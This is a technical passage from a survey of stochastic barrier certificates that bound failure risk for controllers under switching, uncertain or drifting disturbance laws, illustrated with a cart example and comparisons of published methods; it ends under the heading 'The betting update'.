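A continuous version of the cart obeys dx = −0.69x dt + σ dW. Without noise, its distance from the middle halves in each unit of time, as the discrete cart's did in each step. The noise level σ² is 0.01 in calm weather and 1 in the severe storm, and T = 20. The two carts differ somewhat because the controller now damps each push while it is still arriving. In calm weather alone, applying the generator to V = x² gives −1.39x² + 0.01, so c = 0.01 and the bound is again 5%, but it now covers every moment of the run, including those between steps.

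With storms, let calm weather turn stormy at rate 1/190 and storms end at rate 0.1. Score calm positions as x² and every stormy position as 4, as if the cart had already failed. In calm weather the generator is

−1.39x² + 0.01 + (4 − x²)/190 ≤ 0.031,

and in a storm it is 0.1(x² − 4), which is negative on the track. The bound from a calm start is 15.5%, the same as in discrete time.

Brownian motion has continuous paths, so it rules out sudden gusts of ±2, even rare ones. A jump diffusion allows such gusts, and its generator has an extra term equal to the gust rate times the expected change in score at a gust. If gusts of ±2 strike at rate 0.0025 and replace the Brownian noise, the generator of x² still has a maximum of 0.01, and the bound is still 5%. The true risk is 1 − e^(−0.05), or 4.9%.

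But a designer who assumes only Brownian noise can use V = x⁴ and prove a bound of 0.04%. With gusts, the true probability would be 120 times that bound. Kong and colleagues' systems, for example, have only Brownian noise.

### Switching rates that depend on the state

Suppose that ice gets more common towards the edges of the cart's track, so that the cart slips into an icy regime at rate 0.1x². The rate is zero in the middle and 0.4 at the edge. Count every entry onto ice as a failure. The generator on dry track is then

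−1.39x² + 0.01 + 0.1x²(4 − x²) ≤ 0.01,

because the controller's pull towards the middle outweighs the regime term everywhere. The bound is 5%, as if there were no ice. If the designer had replaced the rate by its largest value, 0.4, c would have been 1.61 and the bound useless. A state-dependent rate lets the proof give the controller credit for keeping away from the ice.

It also makes the regime depend on the controller. The certificate x² + s_i(n) from the previous section relied on the expected number of storm steps being the same for every position, which is not true here. If a retrained controller runs the cart closer to the edge, the cart will meet ice more often, so old records of how often it met ice will no longer apply.

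A forced switch needs a separate condition because no finite rate describes it. Wisniewski and colleagues require the function's value at the boundary to equal its expected value just after the jump, so that the generator formula applies. A safety bound only requires that the expected value after the jump be no higher than the value at the boundary. At the edge of a mapped patch of ice, this means V_ice(x) ≤ V_dry(x) wherever the car can drive onto the ice. The score on dry asphalt therefore has to rise as the car nears the ice, until it is at least as high as the score on the ice.

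### Published certificates and their assumptions about switching

Prajna (2005), in *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification*, extended certificates to piecewise deterministic processes, switching diffusions and a broader class of stochastic hybrid systems. He presents this as the first computational method to give a verifiable upper bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe set. Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas (2007) set out the approach in *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates*. Switching in these models is random, and the designer has to know its probability law.

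Prajna's certificates are supermartingales, so c = 0 and the bound V_i(x_0)/C holds with no time limit. Anand, Jagtap and Zamani (2019), in *Verification of Switched Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates*, object that this presupposes a stable system whose noise vanishes at the equilibrium. For example, the cart is certain to fail eventually under unending Gaussian noise, so no valid bound on its failure probability over unlimited time can be below 1.

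Anand and colleagues therefore let the certificate grow in expectation but limit the time horizon. They also let c vary with time, which replaces cT in the bound with the integral of c. If the wind follows a known daily cycle, the bound then reflects its average effect over the run, whereas a constant c would have to cover the windiest hour. They use several certificates for some forms of random switching and one common certificate for arbitrary switching.

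They also verify requirements more complex than "stay out of the unsafe set". Their example is a system in the plane with two regimes. After leaving its starting region, the system may visit either of two regions but not both. They use an automaton, a small diagram that records which regions the path has visited, to break every violation into a sequence of simpler events of the form "reach this region from that one". A certificate bounds the probability of each event, and together these bounds give an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

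The example breaks the paper's assumption that velocities grow at most linearly with the state, because in the second regime the first coordinate has velocity −0.1ξ_1². Without noise, a path that starts at ξ_1 = −5, the centre of the starting region, diverges to minus infinity within two units of time. Both forbidden regions lie in the opposite direction, so this alone doesn't invalidate bounds on the probability of reaching them, but it makes the example a poor model of a physical system.

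*Safety Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Lavaei, Soudjani and Frazzoli, 2022) combines Brownian noise, Poisson jumps and discrete resets of the state. The time between resets is between q_1τ and q_2τ, where τ is the control period and q_1 and q_2 are whole numbers. The timing of a reset within that window needs no probability distribution; only the resulting state is random. The dynamics are the same before and after a reset, so the model has no separate disturbance regimes, such as calm and stormy, unless someone adds them.

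The certificate depends on x and on a counter z, the number of control periods since the last reset. Suppose that the score shrinks at rate κ_1 between resets and that a reset multiplies it by up to κ_2 > 1 in expectation. The method multiplies the score by e^(κ_1τεz), with ε between 0 and 1. This factor grows between resets, offsetting part of the shrinkage, and drops back to 1 at each reset, offsetting the score's growth there. This works if κ_2 < e^(κ_1τq_1), so that even the shortest interval between resets shrinks the score by more than a reset can raise it.

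The constants in the printed theorem are wrong, however. Lavaei and colleagues set the threshold for unsafe states as if the counter were always at least q_1, although it is zero right after a reset. For example, if the cart moves without noise, a reset occurs after every unit of time, and a gust of ±2 strikes at each reset with probability 0.25%, then the risk over twenty resets is 4.9%. The printed constants, with ε = 0.9, give an upper bound of only 2.8%. Using the threshold that holds at z = 0 gives a valid bound of 9.5%.

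### Dwell times with memory

Constant switching rates imply memoryless dwell times. If storms last ten steps on average, a storm that reaches its ninth step has a 10% chance of ending there, the same chance it had at its second. By contrast, a weather front that takes about ten steps to pass almost never ends at step 2 and is nearly over at step 9.

In the extreme case, every storm lasts exactly ten steps. The controller u = −x returns the discrete cart to the middle before each push, so each step of the severe storm carries a 4.55% risk.

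| Storm steps still to survive | Fixed length of ten | Memoryless, average ten |
|---|---|---|
| Launch at the first storm step | 37% | 32% |
| Launch at the tenth storm step | 4.6% | 32% |

The memoryless model underestimates the chance of survival for a late launch and overestimates it for an early one, so a designer can't assume the model is conservative. The overestimate comes from the spread in storm duration. When every storm step carries the same risk, the chance of surviving n steps is a convex function of n, so spreading the duration around a fixed average raises the average chance of survival.

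In a semi-Markov model, where each regime has its own distribution of durations, the rate at which a regime ends depends on its age a, the time since it began. The pair (x, i) is then no longer Markov, but adding the age to the state repairs this, as adding the regime did in discrete time. The certificate becomes V_i(x, a), its generator gains the term ∂V_i/∂a because age increases at rate 1, and the regime term becomes

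Σ_{j≠i} λ_ij(x, a)(V_j(x, 0) − V_i(x, a)),

since the new regime starts at age zero. Formally, age is one more physical coordinate, and the semi-Markov model is a special case of state-dependent switching.

In the previous section, x² + s_i(n) gave no useful bound for a launch in a storm, but taking the storm's age into account can give one. If storms last exactly ten steps and the launch comes at the tenth step of a storm, the expected sum of squared disturbances over twenty steps is about 1.87, and the bound is 47%.

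The amount of computation depends on how finely the proof divides age. With ages up to twenty steps in each regime, the cart's 800 cells become 16,000. An approximation that needs fewer cells splits the storm into consecutive memoryless stages. Five stages averaging two steps each keep the average storm at ten steps but make very short and very long storms much rarer, and the cart then needs six regimes, or 2,400 cells. In both cases the designer must know when the storm began or use the worst age.

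The most similar published construction is the counter of Lavaei and colleagues, which records the time since the last reset but attaches no probabilities to it. The application above to the age of a weather regime is an inference from the mathematics.

### Neural certificates in continuous time

The methods of Prajna and of Lavaei and colleagues search for polynomial certificates by writing the conditions as sums of squares, which cannot be negative. This requires polynomial equations of motion, and a typical neural controller is not a polynomial. Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025) therefore trained neural certificates for a given controller in continuous time, then checked them cell by cell. Neustroev and colleagues' examples were two-dimensional, as Kong and colleagues note.

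Kong and colleagues run the check during training. They differentiate the certificate network by hand, layer by layer, and build a second network with the same weights whose output is the generator. Interval propagation through this second network bounds the generator on each cell. Because the method needs the certificate's second derivatives, the certificate network uses smooth units instead of ReLUs. The method doesn't need the controller's derivatives because the controller appears only in the velocity. During training, the program splits the cells with the worst violations and merges neighbouring cells that satisfy the conditions by a comfortable margin.

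On a two-dimensional pendulum, the new method needed 9,227 cells, compared with 49,306 for the earlier method, but ran about three times as long. On a three-dimensional test system, the earlier method ran out of memory, while the new one finished in eleven minutes. In five dimensions, the new method needed 342,208 cells and about 32 hours.

In the most realistic case, a controller and its certificate were designed together for NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft as it moves from near-hover to forward flight. Training took 23 hours for a model with three state variables, and the result guarantees success with probability 95%. The guarantee assumes a single noise model throughout the transition, so it does not cover an aircraft that flies from calm air into a storm.

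All of that is published. None of these systems has regimes, and what follows is an inference from the form of the generator.

With M regimes, training would need M certificate networks, or one network with M outputs, and an inequality for each regime on every cell. The regime term adds little computation because it contains values of V_j and no derivatives. All the inequalities can go into one loss, and a loss of zero would prove that they all hold. This would remove a step that a separate verifier needs, which is rechecking the calm-weather inequalities after each change to the storm certificate.

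The interval bounds would become somewhat looser if the program bounded V_i and V_j separately, because it would ignore that both depend on the same x. For a constant rate and exact ranges, the error in the regime term is at most λ_ij times the smaller of the two functions' variations across the cell. This error hardly matters at the cart's rate of 1/190, but a rate of 100 would force the program to use much smaller cells. If the state also jumps at a switch, the program has to bound V_j over the region where the cell's states land, which may be far from the cell.

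Adding age as a coordinate would increase computation more than adding a second regime. A second regime doubles the number of inequalities, but going from four dimensions to five multiplied the running time by 27 in Kong and colleagues' tests. Age might add less running time than a typical fifth coordinate, since it has no noise and always advances at the same speed.

Kong and colleagues' sampling method for higher dimensions optimises only the last layer of the certificate, which makes the search a linear program. The regime term is linear in the certificate functions, so optimising the last layers of all M functions together would still be a linear program, but it would need more samples because there would be more weights to choose. The guarantee would still leave out a small set of states. The designer would have to take enough samples from each regime, because a rare regime such as a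 storm could otherwise fall entirely within that set.

The verifier would also need the switching rates on every cell, but bounds are enough if the storm score is at least as high as the calm score at every position. It can then use an upper bound on the rate at which storms begin and a lower bound on the rate at which they end, because errors in those directions only make the computed generator larger.

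## When the switching law is unknown: worst-case and distributionally robust guarantees

The certificates for Markov jump systems and switching diffusions require the switching probabilities, or at least bounds on them. A log may be too short for estimating either, and the wind records showed that even a long log can leave the number of regimes uncertain. Assuming less about the switching gives a guarantee that covers more situations, but usually lowers the certified probability of safety.

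### From a known chain to arbitrary switching

Four assumptions are common, from the strongest to the weakest:

- The designer knows the transition matrix. The guarantee holds for that Markov chain only.
- The designer knows an interval for each transition probability. The guarantee holds for every chain within the intervals, even one whose probabilities vary from step to step.
- The designer knows a limit on how long regimes last, or on how many steps of a run are stormy. The guarantee holds for every sequence of regimes within the limit and needs no switching probabilities.
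- The designer knows only the list of regimes. The guarantee holds under arbitrary switching, which means for every possible sequence.

The ranking is approximate, because a Markov chain allows twenty stormy steps in a row, however improbable, which a limit of two stormy steps would rule out.

The cart's proof needs little change when the switching probabilities are known only to within intervals. The certificate that counts every storm as a failure requires only an upper limit on the chance that a storm follows a calm step. With a limit of 1/95, twice the earlier value, the bound on the failure probability from a calm start rises from 15.5% to 26%. The chance may vary from step to step within that limit, so the proof still holds if the weather follows a daily cycle.

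### One certificate for every regime

For arbitrary switching, the simplest tool is a common certificate, a single function B that satisfies the growth condition in every regime:

E_i[B(f_i(x, π(x), w))] ≤ B(x) + c for every safe x and every regime i.

Whatever regime holds at step k, the expected score then rises by at most c. Line (★) therefore holds for every sequence of regimes, and so does the bound (B(x_0) + Nc)/C. This is true even if an adversary, an imaginary opponent who picks the regime, watches the cart and waits for the worst moment to switch, as long as it cannot foresee the gust itself.

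With calm weather and the severe storm as the two regimes, x² is a common certificate for the cart, but its bound of 5 on the failure probability is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The controller halves the cart's position at every step, so the stronger condition that Lavaei and Frazzoli use for Markov jump systems also applies, and it gives a bound of 1 − 0.75²⁰, or 99.7%. This bound is hardly more useful, but it is exact if the storm consists of gusts of ±2 with probability 25% per step and the cart spends all twenty steps in it.

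A common certificate may not exist because some sequence of regimes is dangerous. But Anand, Jungers and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Completeness and Ordering of Path-Complete Barrier Functions* that the conditions on a common barrier function are restrictive, so a search can fail even when every sequence is safe. In principle, a noise-free system that is safe under every sequence has a common barrier function: the function that equals 0 on every state reachable from the start and 1 everywhere else. But this function jumps at the edge of the reachable set, which may be impossible to compute, and a search among low-degree polynomials or small networks will not find it.

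*Synthesizing Min-Max Control Barrier Functions For Switched Affine Systems* (Kamali, Berger and Sankaranarayanan, 2025) addresses an easier problem, in which the controller chooses the regime. The barrier condition then has to hold for only one regime at each state, whereas it has to hold for every regime when the weather determines the regime.

### Limits on storm steps and dwell times

Suppose at most m of the cart's twenty steps are stormy, at times not known in advance. Each stormy step adds at most 1 to the expected score and each calm step adds at most 0.01, so the risk is at most (m + (20 − m) × 0.01)/4. The stronger condition gives the bound 1 − 0.75^m × 0.9975^(20−m).

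| Storm steps, at most | Simple bound | Sharper bound | Actual risk, Gaussian noise, storm steps in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 4.9% | negligible |
| 1 | 30% | 28.5% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 55% | 46% | 11% |
| 3 | 79% | 60% | 17% |
| 4 | none | 70% | 23% |

The sharper bound equals the true risk if the noise consists of gusts of ±2 with the right variances, so no bound based only on means and variances can improve on it. Both bounds also hold if an adversary watches the cart and then chooses when the storm steps occur.

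The limit of one storm step may itself be uncertain. If the chance of exceeding it is at most 2%, the risk of failure is at most 28.5% + 2% = 30.5%.

Control theorists usually assume a minimum dwell time, but that alone doesn't limit the number of storm steps, because a storm could still fill the whole run. For the cart, limiting them requires a maximum length for storms and a minimum length for calm spells. If storms last at most two steps and calm spells at least 18, a 20-step run contains at most two storm steps, and the sharper bound is 46%. If calm spells can be as short as 10 steps, a run can contain four storm steps, and the bound rises to 70%.

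### Certificates on a graph

A proof that uses a storm limit must track the number of storm steps, which a graph can encode. For a limit of two, the graph has three nodes, labelled 2, 1 and 0 for the number of storm steps still allowed. A calm step stays at the same node. A storm step moves from 2 to 1 or from 1 to 0, and no storm edge leaves 0.

Suppose node j has the certificate V_j(x) = x² + 0.99j. On a calm edge, the certificate's expected value rises by at most 0.01. On a storm edge, the noise adds 1 but the term 0.99j falls by 0.99, so the rise is again at most 0.01. With c = 0.01 and a start at node 2, the bound is (1.98 + 0.2)/4 = 54.5%, which is the simple bound from the table.

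Anand, Jungers and colleagues study such graphs for systems without noise in which any sequence of regimes may occur. Each node v has its own barrier function B_v, with

- B_v(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state;
- B_v(x) > 0 at every unsafe state;
- B_v′(f_σ(x)) ≤ B_v(x) for every x and every edge from v to v′ labelled with regime σ.

A graph is path-complete if every finite sequence of regimes matches the labels along some path. Along that path, the score starts at or below zero and never rises, so the state can never be unsafe, whatever the sequence. A common certificate is the special case of one node with a loop for each regime. Multiple certificates assign a function to each regime and add conditions at the switches, which corresponds to a graph with one node per regime. Larger graphs can encode more of the past but require finding more functions.

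Anand and colleagues show that any graph that misses even one possible sequence is unsound, by constructing an unsafe system that satisfies all the graph's conditions. For example, if the missing sequence is 1, 2, 1, the system has four coordinates. Rule 1 moves the value in the first coordinate to the second and the value in the third to the fourth. Rule 2 moves the value in the second to the third. Each rule sets the coordinates that receive no value to zero. A value can therefore move from the first coordinate to the fourth only under the sequence 1, 2, 1, which no path in the graph represents. They also give a test for comparing two path-complete graphs. If a simulation relation holds between them, one graph's conditions are no more conservative than the other's for any system.

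If only some sequences can occur, the graph has to match only those, as the storm-counting graph does. Noise adds a complication, absent from the noise-free theory, in graphs where the right edge to take now depends on which regime comes next. The proof still works if the sequence is fixed in advance, but an adversary who reacts to the gusts has not yet chosen the next regime when the edge must be chosen. The proof also works against such an adversary if every node has an outgoing edge for each regime that can occur there, because the current regime then determines the next node before the gust arrives.

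### Learned barrier functions under arbitrary switching

A neural network can serve as the common certificate. *State transition learning with limited data for safe control* (Fan, Chu and colleagues, 2024) considers continuous-time systems without noise and trains three networks, one each for a barrier function h, a Lyapunov function and the controller. The barrier function is non-negative on the safe set, and in every regime it must change at a rate of at least −λh, so it can approach zero but not cross it. Training penalises violations of the conditions at sampled states. The training data come from only one of two regimes, and the method uses an estimated model for the other.

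One of the two test systems is a robot arm whose load changes either at random or every half second. The heavier load doubles the arm's inertia and triples the torque from gravity. Under random switching, the new controller's average error in the arm's angle was 0.58, compared with 0.84 for a network trained only to imitate an expert controller from the same limited data. Both controllers kept the arm within its limits, as did the expert, an ordinary linear-quadratic regulator, and each system was tested from only one starting state. The experiment is therefore evidence of good tracking, but it provides little evidence about whether the barrier function made the arm safer.

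The result is also not a proof. Fan and colleagues write that the learned barrier "may not rigorously guarantee safety", and they saw possible violations of the limits after too little training. A proof would require running the cell-by-cell check from the first section on the same certificate network, once for each regime.

### Ambiguity sets

Disturbance laws need not come from a short list of regimes. An ambiguity set is a set 𝒫 of disturbance laws, any of which may be the true one. A certificate is distributionally robust if its growth condition holds for the worst of them:

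sup over μ in 𝒫 of E_μ[B(f(x, π(x), w))] ≤ B(x) + c.

The cart's original certificate already has this property for the set of all laws with mean zero and a standard deviation of at most 0.1. Other ambiguity sets contain all laws within some distance of a nominal law, such as the distribution of logged data. This is often the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability mass must move to turn one law into the other. The version used here is the smallest root-mean-square distance the mass can travel.

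Let 𝒫 contain every law within Wasserstein distance ε of the calm Gaussian. For B = x² and ε up to 0.3, the worst law gives c = (0.1 + ε)², so the bound is 5 × (0.1 + ε)²:

- 11.25% for ε = 0.05;
- 20% for ε = 0.1;
- 45% for ε = 0.2.

The distance between two Gaussians with mean zero is the difference between their standard deviations, so a radius of 0.2 is just enough to include the milder storm, whose standard deviation is 0.3. The bound of 45% is the same as for that storm alone, although the set also contains steady side winds of up to 0.2 and gusts of ±2 in roughly 1% of steps. Including the severe storm would require a radius of 0.9, and the bound would again prove nothing.

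### One unknown law, or a new one at every step

Two guarantees over the same ambiguity set can differ greatly in strength. A fixed-law guarantee limits the risk for each law in the set, provided that law holds throughout the run. A per-step guarantee, unlike a fixed-law one, covers drift and regime switching within the set, because it limits the risk even if an adversary picks a new law from the set at every step in response to everything that has happened so far.

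The difference can be as large as that between no risk and certain failure. For example, an overcorrecting controller, u = −1.5x, gives the cart the dynamics x_{k+1} = −0.5x_k + w_k. Suppose the ambiguity set contains two steady winds, w = 1.1 and w = −1.1. If either wind lasts for the whole run, the cart stays within 1.1 of the middle, so the fixed-law guarantee is a failure probability of zero. If the wind reverses at every step, the positions are 1.1, −1.65, 1.925 and −2.06, and the cart leaves the track at the fourth step.

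A proof covers switching if a single certificate B satisfies the growth condition for every law in the set. Line (★) then holds at each step whichever law applies, so the guarantee is per-step. If each law has its own certificate, the proof covers only runs in which one law holds throughout. Each of the two steady winds has its own certificate, but no single certificate can cover both, because alternating between them is unsafe.

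The per-step guarantee requires the law of w_k given the past, not just the histogram, to lie in the set. The cart's certificate therefore doesn't cover the two-step gusts from the second section, because their mean is zero overall but not after the first push.

Sets of distributions built from data need similar caution, because their confidence level covers only sampling error. If the sample comes from calm weather, the set is built around the calm-weather distribution, and a per-step guarantee covers a change in the weather only if the new distribution is still in the set.

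### Interval Markov decision processes

When no certificate of a convenient form exists, a computer can calculate the worst case on a finite model. It divides the state space into cells and bounds the probability of moving from each cell to every other one. Adding a choice of actions in each cell gives an interval Markov decision process (interval MDP), a decision model whose transition probabilities lie in intervals. *Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2022) defines the best policy for such a model as the one that maximises the chance of success under the least favourable probabilities in the intervals. *Efficiency through Uncertainty*, an earlier paper by Cauchi, Laurenti and colleagues, builds interval MDPs from stochastic hybrid systems with linear dynamics.

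The worst case is easy to compute for one step. Suppose that from some cell the next state is

- a good cell, with a later failure risk of 1%, with probability between 60% and 90%;
- a bad cell, with a risk of 20%, with probability between 5% and 30%;
- off the track, with probability between 0% and 10%.

The worst-case calculation first gives each outcome its lowest probability, which leaves 35% to distribute. It assigns this remainder to the worst outcomes first, with 10% going to leaving the track and 25% to the bad cell. The risk is then 0.6 × 1% + 0.3 × 20% + 10% = 16.6%, while the most favourable choice gives 2.9%. Repeating this calculation backwards from the horizon gives a per-step guarantee, because it finds the worst case separately at each step.

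#### Markov jump systems with uncertain probabilities

*Formal Controller Synthesis for Markov Jump Linear Systems with Uncertain Dynamics* (Rickard, Badings and colleagues, 2022) applies interval MDPs to Markov jump systems with linear dynamics. The method estimates the noise in each regime from samples, which must be i.i.d. within the regime. If the designer knows intervals for the switching probabilities, each state of the interval MDP pairs a cell with a regime, and the method multiplies the motion and switching intervals. If the switching is completely unknown, the states are cells alone. The method then widens each motion interval to contain the intervals of all regimes and keeps only the actions feasible in every regime.

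Rickard and colleagues tested both versions on a two-room building in which a fan heater and a radiator can swap places. Both rooms had to reach between 22 and 23°C within 32 steps without leaving the range from 20 to 25°C. The model for unknown switching had about one-eighteenth as many transitions, but they describe its certified probabilities as much more conservative. They show the difference in colour maps and give no average.

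Their other benchmark is closer to the cart, but it doesn't test uncertain switching because the controller knows the switching probabilities exactly. A drone flies past obstacles in wind that switches between noise levels of 0.15 and 1.5. With six state variables and two regimes, the model had 51,030 states and, with 100 noise samples, 92.7 million transitions. Computing the intervals took 70 minutes.

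#### Wasserstein sets on nonlinear benchmarks

*Efficient Strategy Synthesis for Switched Stochastic Systems with Distributional Uncertainty* (Gracia, Boskos and colleagues, 2022) considers systems in which the controller chooses among a finite set of motion rules and the law of the added noise lies in a Wasserstein ball. Its model limits the total transport of probability between cells. A plain interval MDP bounds each transition separately, so its worst case can combine extremes that no single law in the ball would produce together. This larger ambiguity set can make the resulting guarantee more conservative.

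On a vehicle that has 40 steps to reach a target among obstacles, they measured the average gap between the upper and lower bounds on the probability of success:

| Model | Radius of the ball | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Transport budget | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Transport budget | 0.010 | 0.18 |
| Transport budget | 0.015 | 0.33 |
| Plain intervals | 0.005 | 0.83 |

Tripling the radius lowered the certified probability of success by 0.28 on average and left the upper bound unchanged. On a nonlinear system with four motion rules, the gap between the two bounds was 0.25 at a radius of 0.05. On a system with five linear rules, Gracia and colleagues chose a ball that includes Gaussians with 1.7 times the nominal covariance, to allow for shifts in the noise. The gap there was 0.13, and the vast majority of simulated runs succeeded.

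Their correctness theorem assumes that the noise follows the same unknown law from the ball at every step. But the computation takes the worst transition probabilities that any law in the ball could produce at each step, so the lower bound should also hold if the law changes from step to step inside the ball. This is an inference from the recursion, and the simulations do not test it, because each draws its noise from one fixed law.

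None of these controllers is a neural network. For a fixed network, the same recursion would need only one action per cell. A verifier would bound the network's output over the cell and use those bounds to compute the transition intervals. Looser bounds would make the intervals wider.

### Are worst-case guarantees too cautious?

Worst-case sets can make a safety guarantee vacuous, as allowing unlimited storms did for the cart. They can also make a controller too cautious. A controller designed for the least favourable switching law may take a long detour, or never set off, to avoid sequences of winds that the set allows but that never occur in practice.

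Some of the conservatism comes from how the bounds are computed and can be removed without changing the assumptions. In the vehicle example, replacing plain intervals with a transport budget cut the gap from 0.83 to 0.05 for the same set of laws, but increased the computation time from 4 to 76 seconds. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) tightens the model by also bounding the probability of reaching whole clusters of cells. A simpler variant fixes each cluster's probability and lets the adversary choose only how it is distributed within the cluster, which avoids linear programming.

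More data can shrink the set, but it does not reduce the difference between the calm and storm laws. In *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2023), the number of noise samples controls the width of the intervals. *Learning-Based Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control of Markovian Switching Systems* (2020) uses data to build high-confidence ambiguity sets for unknown switching probabilities.

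Feedback also keeps uncertainty from building up. *Nonlinear Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimal Control* (2023) uses it to limit the size of the ambiguity sets for the state of a nonlinear system. Suppose the disturbance law for the cart can be off by a distance ε at each step. Without a controller, the law of the cart's position can be off by 20ε after twenty steps, but the controller halves the accumulated error at each step and so always keeps it below 2ε.

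None of this helps if a severe storm can last indefinitely, because the cart's true risk is then at least 61% under any controller. In that case the designer has to exclude some sequences, for example by limiting the number of storm steps based on a forecast or a rule for ending the run. Assuming a single unknown law for the whole run can also raise the certified probability, but the guarantee then doesn't cover switches.

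## Gradual drift and guarantees that expire

Drift is milder than arbitrary switching because the disturbance law changes only slightly at each step. A designer who can bound the rate of change can extend a certificate for today's law into the future. But the small changes add up, so the guarantee weakens over time and eventually proves nothing.

### A growth constant for each step

As in continuous time, the allowance c in the supermartingale proof can differ from step to step. If the expected score can rise by at most c_k at step k, the probability of failure within N steps is at most

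(B(x_0) + c_0 + c_1 + … + c_{N−1})/C.

Suppose the variance of the cart's noise grows as 0.01(1 + 0.1k), so it almost triples by the last of the twenty steps. With B(x) = x², c_k equals the variance at step k, and the sum is 0.01 × (20 + 0.1 × 190) = 0.39. The bound rises from 5% to 0.39/4 = 9.75%. A single constant would have to cover the noisiest step and would give a bound of 14.5%. The summed bound is nearly the best possible, because rare gusts of ±2 with the same variances cause failure with probability 9.3%.

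The bound now depends on when the run starts. Each step of delay adds half a percentage point, so a certificate that the risk is at most 15% is no longer valid for runs that start after step 10. The drift also loosens the bound more for longer runs, so it reaches 100% after 81 steps, compared with 400 under constant noise.

An upper limit on the variance at each step is enough for the proof, which holds even if an adversary chooses the disturbance's distribution within those limits. Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2019), in *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control*, relaxed the constant differently, by letting the allowed growth depend on the state.

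### Adding up the distance between laws

Sometimes the designer knows only that the law moves slowly, not which of its features change. The total-variation distance between two laws is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event:

d(μ, ν) = sup over A of |μ(A) − ν(A)|.

It is 0 for identical laws and 1 for laws that never produce the same value.

This distance gives a safety bound by way of a comparison between two carts that start in the same position. The first cart draws its disturbances from the assumed law and the second from the true one. Let d_k be the distance between the two laws at step k, given the past. The two draws at step k can be linked so that they differ with probability d_k. The carts stay in the same position as long as their draws are equal, so one can fail while the other stays safe only if some pair of draws differs. The probability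 of this is at most d_0 + d_1 + … + d_{N−1}, so the error in the safety probability is also at most this sum.

Now let the law start at the assumed one and drift by at most δ per step. Then d_k is at most kδ, and the error is at most

δ(0 + 1 + … + (N − 1)) = δN(N − 1)/2.

For δ = 0.001 and twenty steps, this error is 0.19, which raises the cart's 5% limit to 24%. The error grows with the square of the horizon, reaching 0.78 at forty steps, and the bound is vacuous from 46 steps on.

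A drift of this size can raise the risk of failure by nearly that much. Suppose the noise is calm and Gaussian except for a gust of ±3, which throws the cart off the track from any position. If the gust's probability starts at zero and rises by 0.001 per step, the cart fails within twenty steps with probability 17.4%, while the risk under the assumed calm law is practically zero. Since the error is added to the certified risk, a certified risk of one in a million also becomes 19%. Keeping the error below one percentage point over twenty steps would require a drift of at most 0.00005 per step.

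Total variation works poorly for the growing variance. If the noise is Gaussian, the summed distance passes 1 at the eleventh step, although the summed growth constants give a risk bound below 10% over all twenty steps. Total variation measures every change in the distribution, including changes among harmless small disturbances, while the growth constant measures only changes that raise the score. However, total variation applies to any safety probability, even one that comes from simulation and has no certificate.

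*Quantitative Approximation of the Probability Distribution of a Markov Process* (2015) uses a similar recursion for the error of a simplified model. Each step multiplies the previous error by a constant and adds a new error. For a safety probability, the constant is 1 because averaging a function over a probability distribution cannot enlarge an error in the function.

Fresh measurements slow the accumulation. Over 100 steps, a drift of 0.001 per step gives a summed distance of 4.95. If the designer could learn the current law exactly every twenty steps, the sum would be only 5 × 0.19 = 0.95, and it would grow in proportion to the horizon rather than to the square of the horizon. But the law keeps drifting while the designer collects the data needed to learn it.

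### Certificates indexed by time

A certificate can also change with time. Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles*, use a separate function B_i for each number i of remaining steps. With scores scaled so that unsafe states have at least 1, the growth condition is

E[B_{i−1}(f(x, w))] ≤ B_i(x) + β_i,

and the risk over H steps is at most B_H(x_0) + β_1 + … + β_H. They prove this by backward induction from the last step, much as Chen and colleagues did for a single function.

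This method lets the unsafe set change from step to step, because the obstacles move. The noise is i.i.d., as in the reach-avoid paper, but the step-by-step proof should also cover a law that drifts in a known way. For the cart, B_i can be a quarter of x² plus the variances still to come. All the β_i are then zero, and the bound is again 9.75%.

Since i counts remaining steps, condition i must use the law that holds at time H − i. The printed theorem gets this indexing wrong for obstacles because it pairs B_i with the obstacle's position at time i. Suppose a robot moves from 0 to 1 in a single step while an obstacle moves from 5 to 1. They collide, but the printed conditions require a high score only at 1 before the step and at 5 after it. The robot is at neither position at the relevant time, so a certificate with zero risk exists despite the collision. Pairing B_i with the obstacle's position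 at time H − i repairs the theorem.

Using a separate function for each time step gives tighter bounds. In their reach-avoid paper, Mazouz and colleagues certified an aircraft model with three state variables over thirty steps. With a single polynomial of degree 24, they showed that the probability of success was at least 70%, and finding the polynomial took 406 seconds. With a separate polynomial of degree 6 for each step, the bound rose to 99%, but the computation took 1,124 seconds. In the worst case, the computation grows with the cube of the number of functions. All these tests used one fixed noise distribution.

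### Testing a safety margin during operation

All the methods so far need a disturbance law, or a limit on its variance, at the start. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) instead starts with a cautious safety margin and reduces it when data from the running system justify a smaller one.

The margin belongs to a safety filter, a program that sits between the controller and the plant. The controller may be a neural network. The filter uses a function h that is non-negative at safe states, and a model that predicts the next state x̂. It changes the controller's command as little as possible, subject to

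h(x̂) − m ≥ (1 − γ)h(x),

where m is the margin and γ limits how fast h may fall. After the step, the filter can compute the barrier loss

Y = max(0, h(x̂) − h(x′)),

where x′ is the actual next state. The loss measures how much worse the step turned out than the model predicted. For the cart, with h(x) = 2 − |x|, a gust of 0.3 towards the nearer edge causes a loss of 0.3, and a small gust towards the middle causes none. If the loss is no greater than m, then h(x′) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x), so a safe system stays safe.

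The margin should be large enough to cover the disturbances, but a large margin slows a robot down. The method assumes a known fallback margin that the loss never exceeds and for which the filter can always find a command. This usually requires bounded disturbances. For a smaller margin m, the exceedance risk is the probability that the next loss exceeds m, given everything known when the filter picks the command. The goal is the smallest margin whose exceedance risk is at most a chosen limit α₀ at every step.

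#### The betting update

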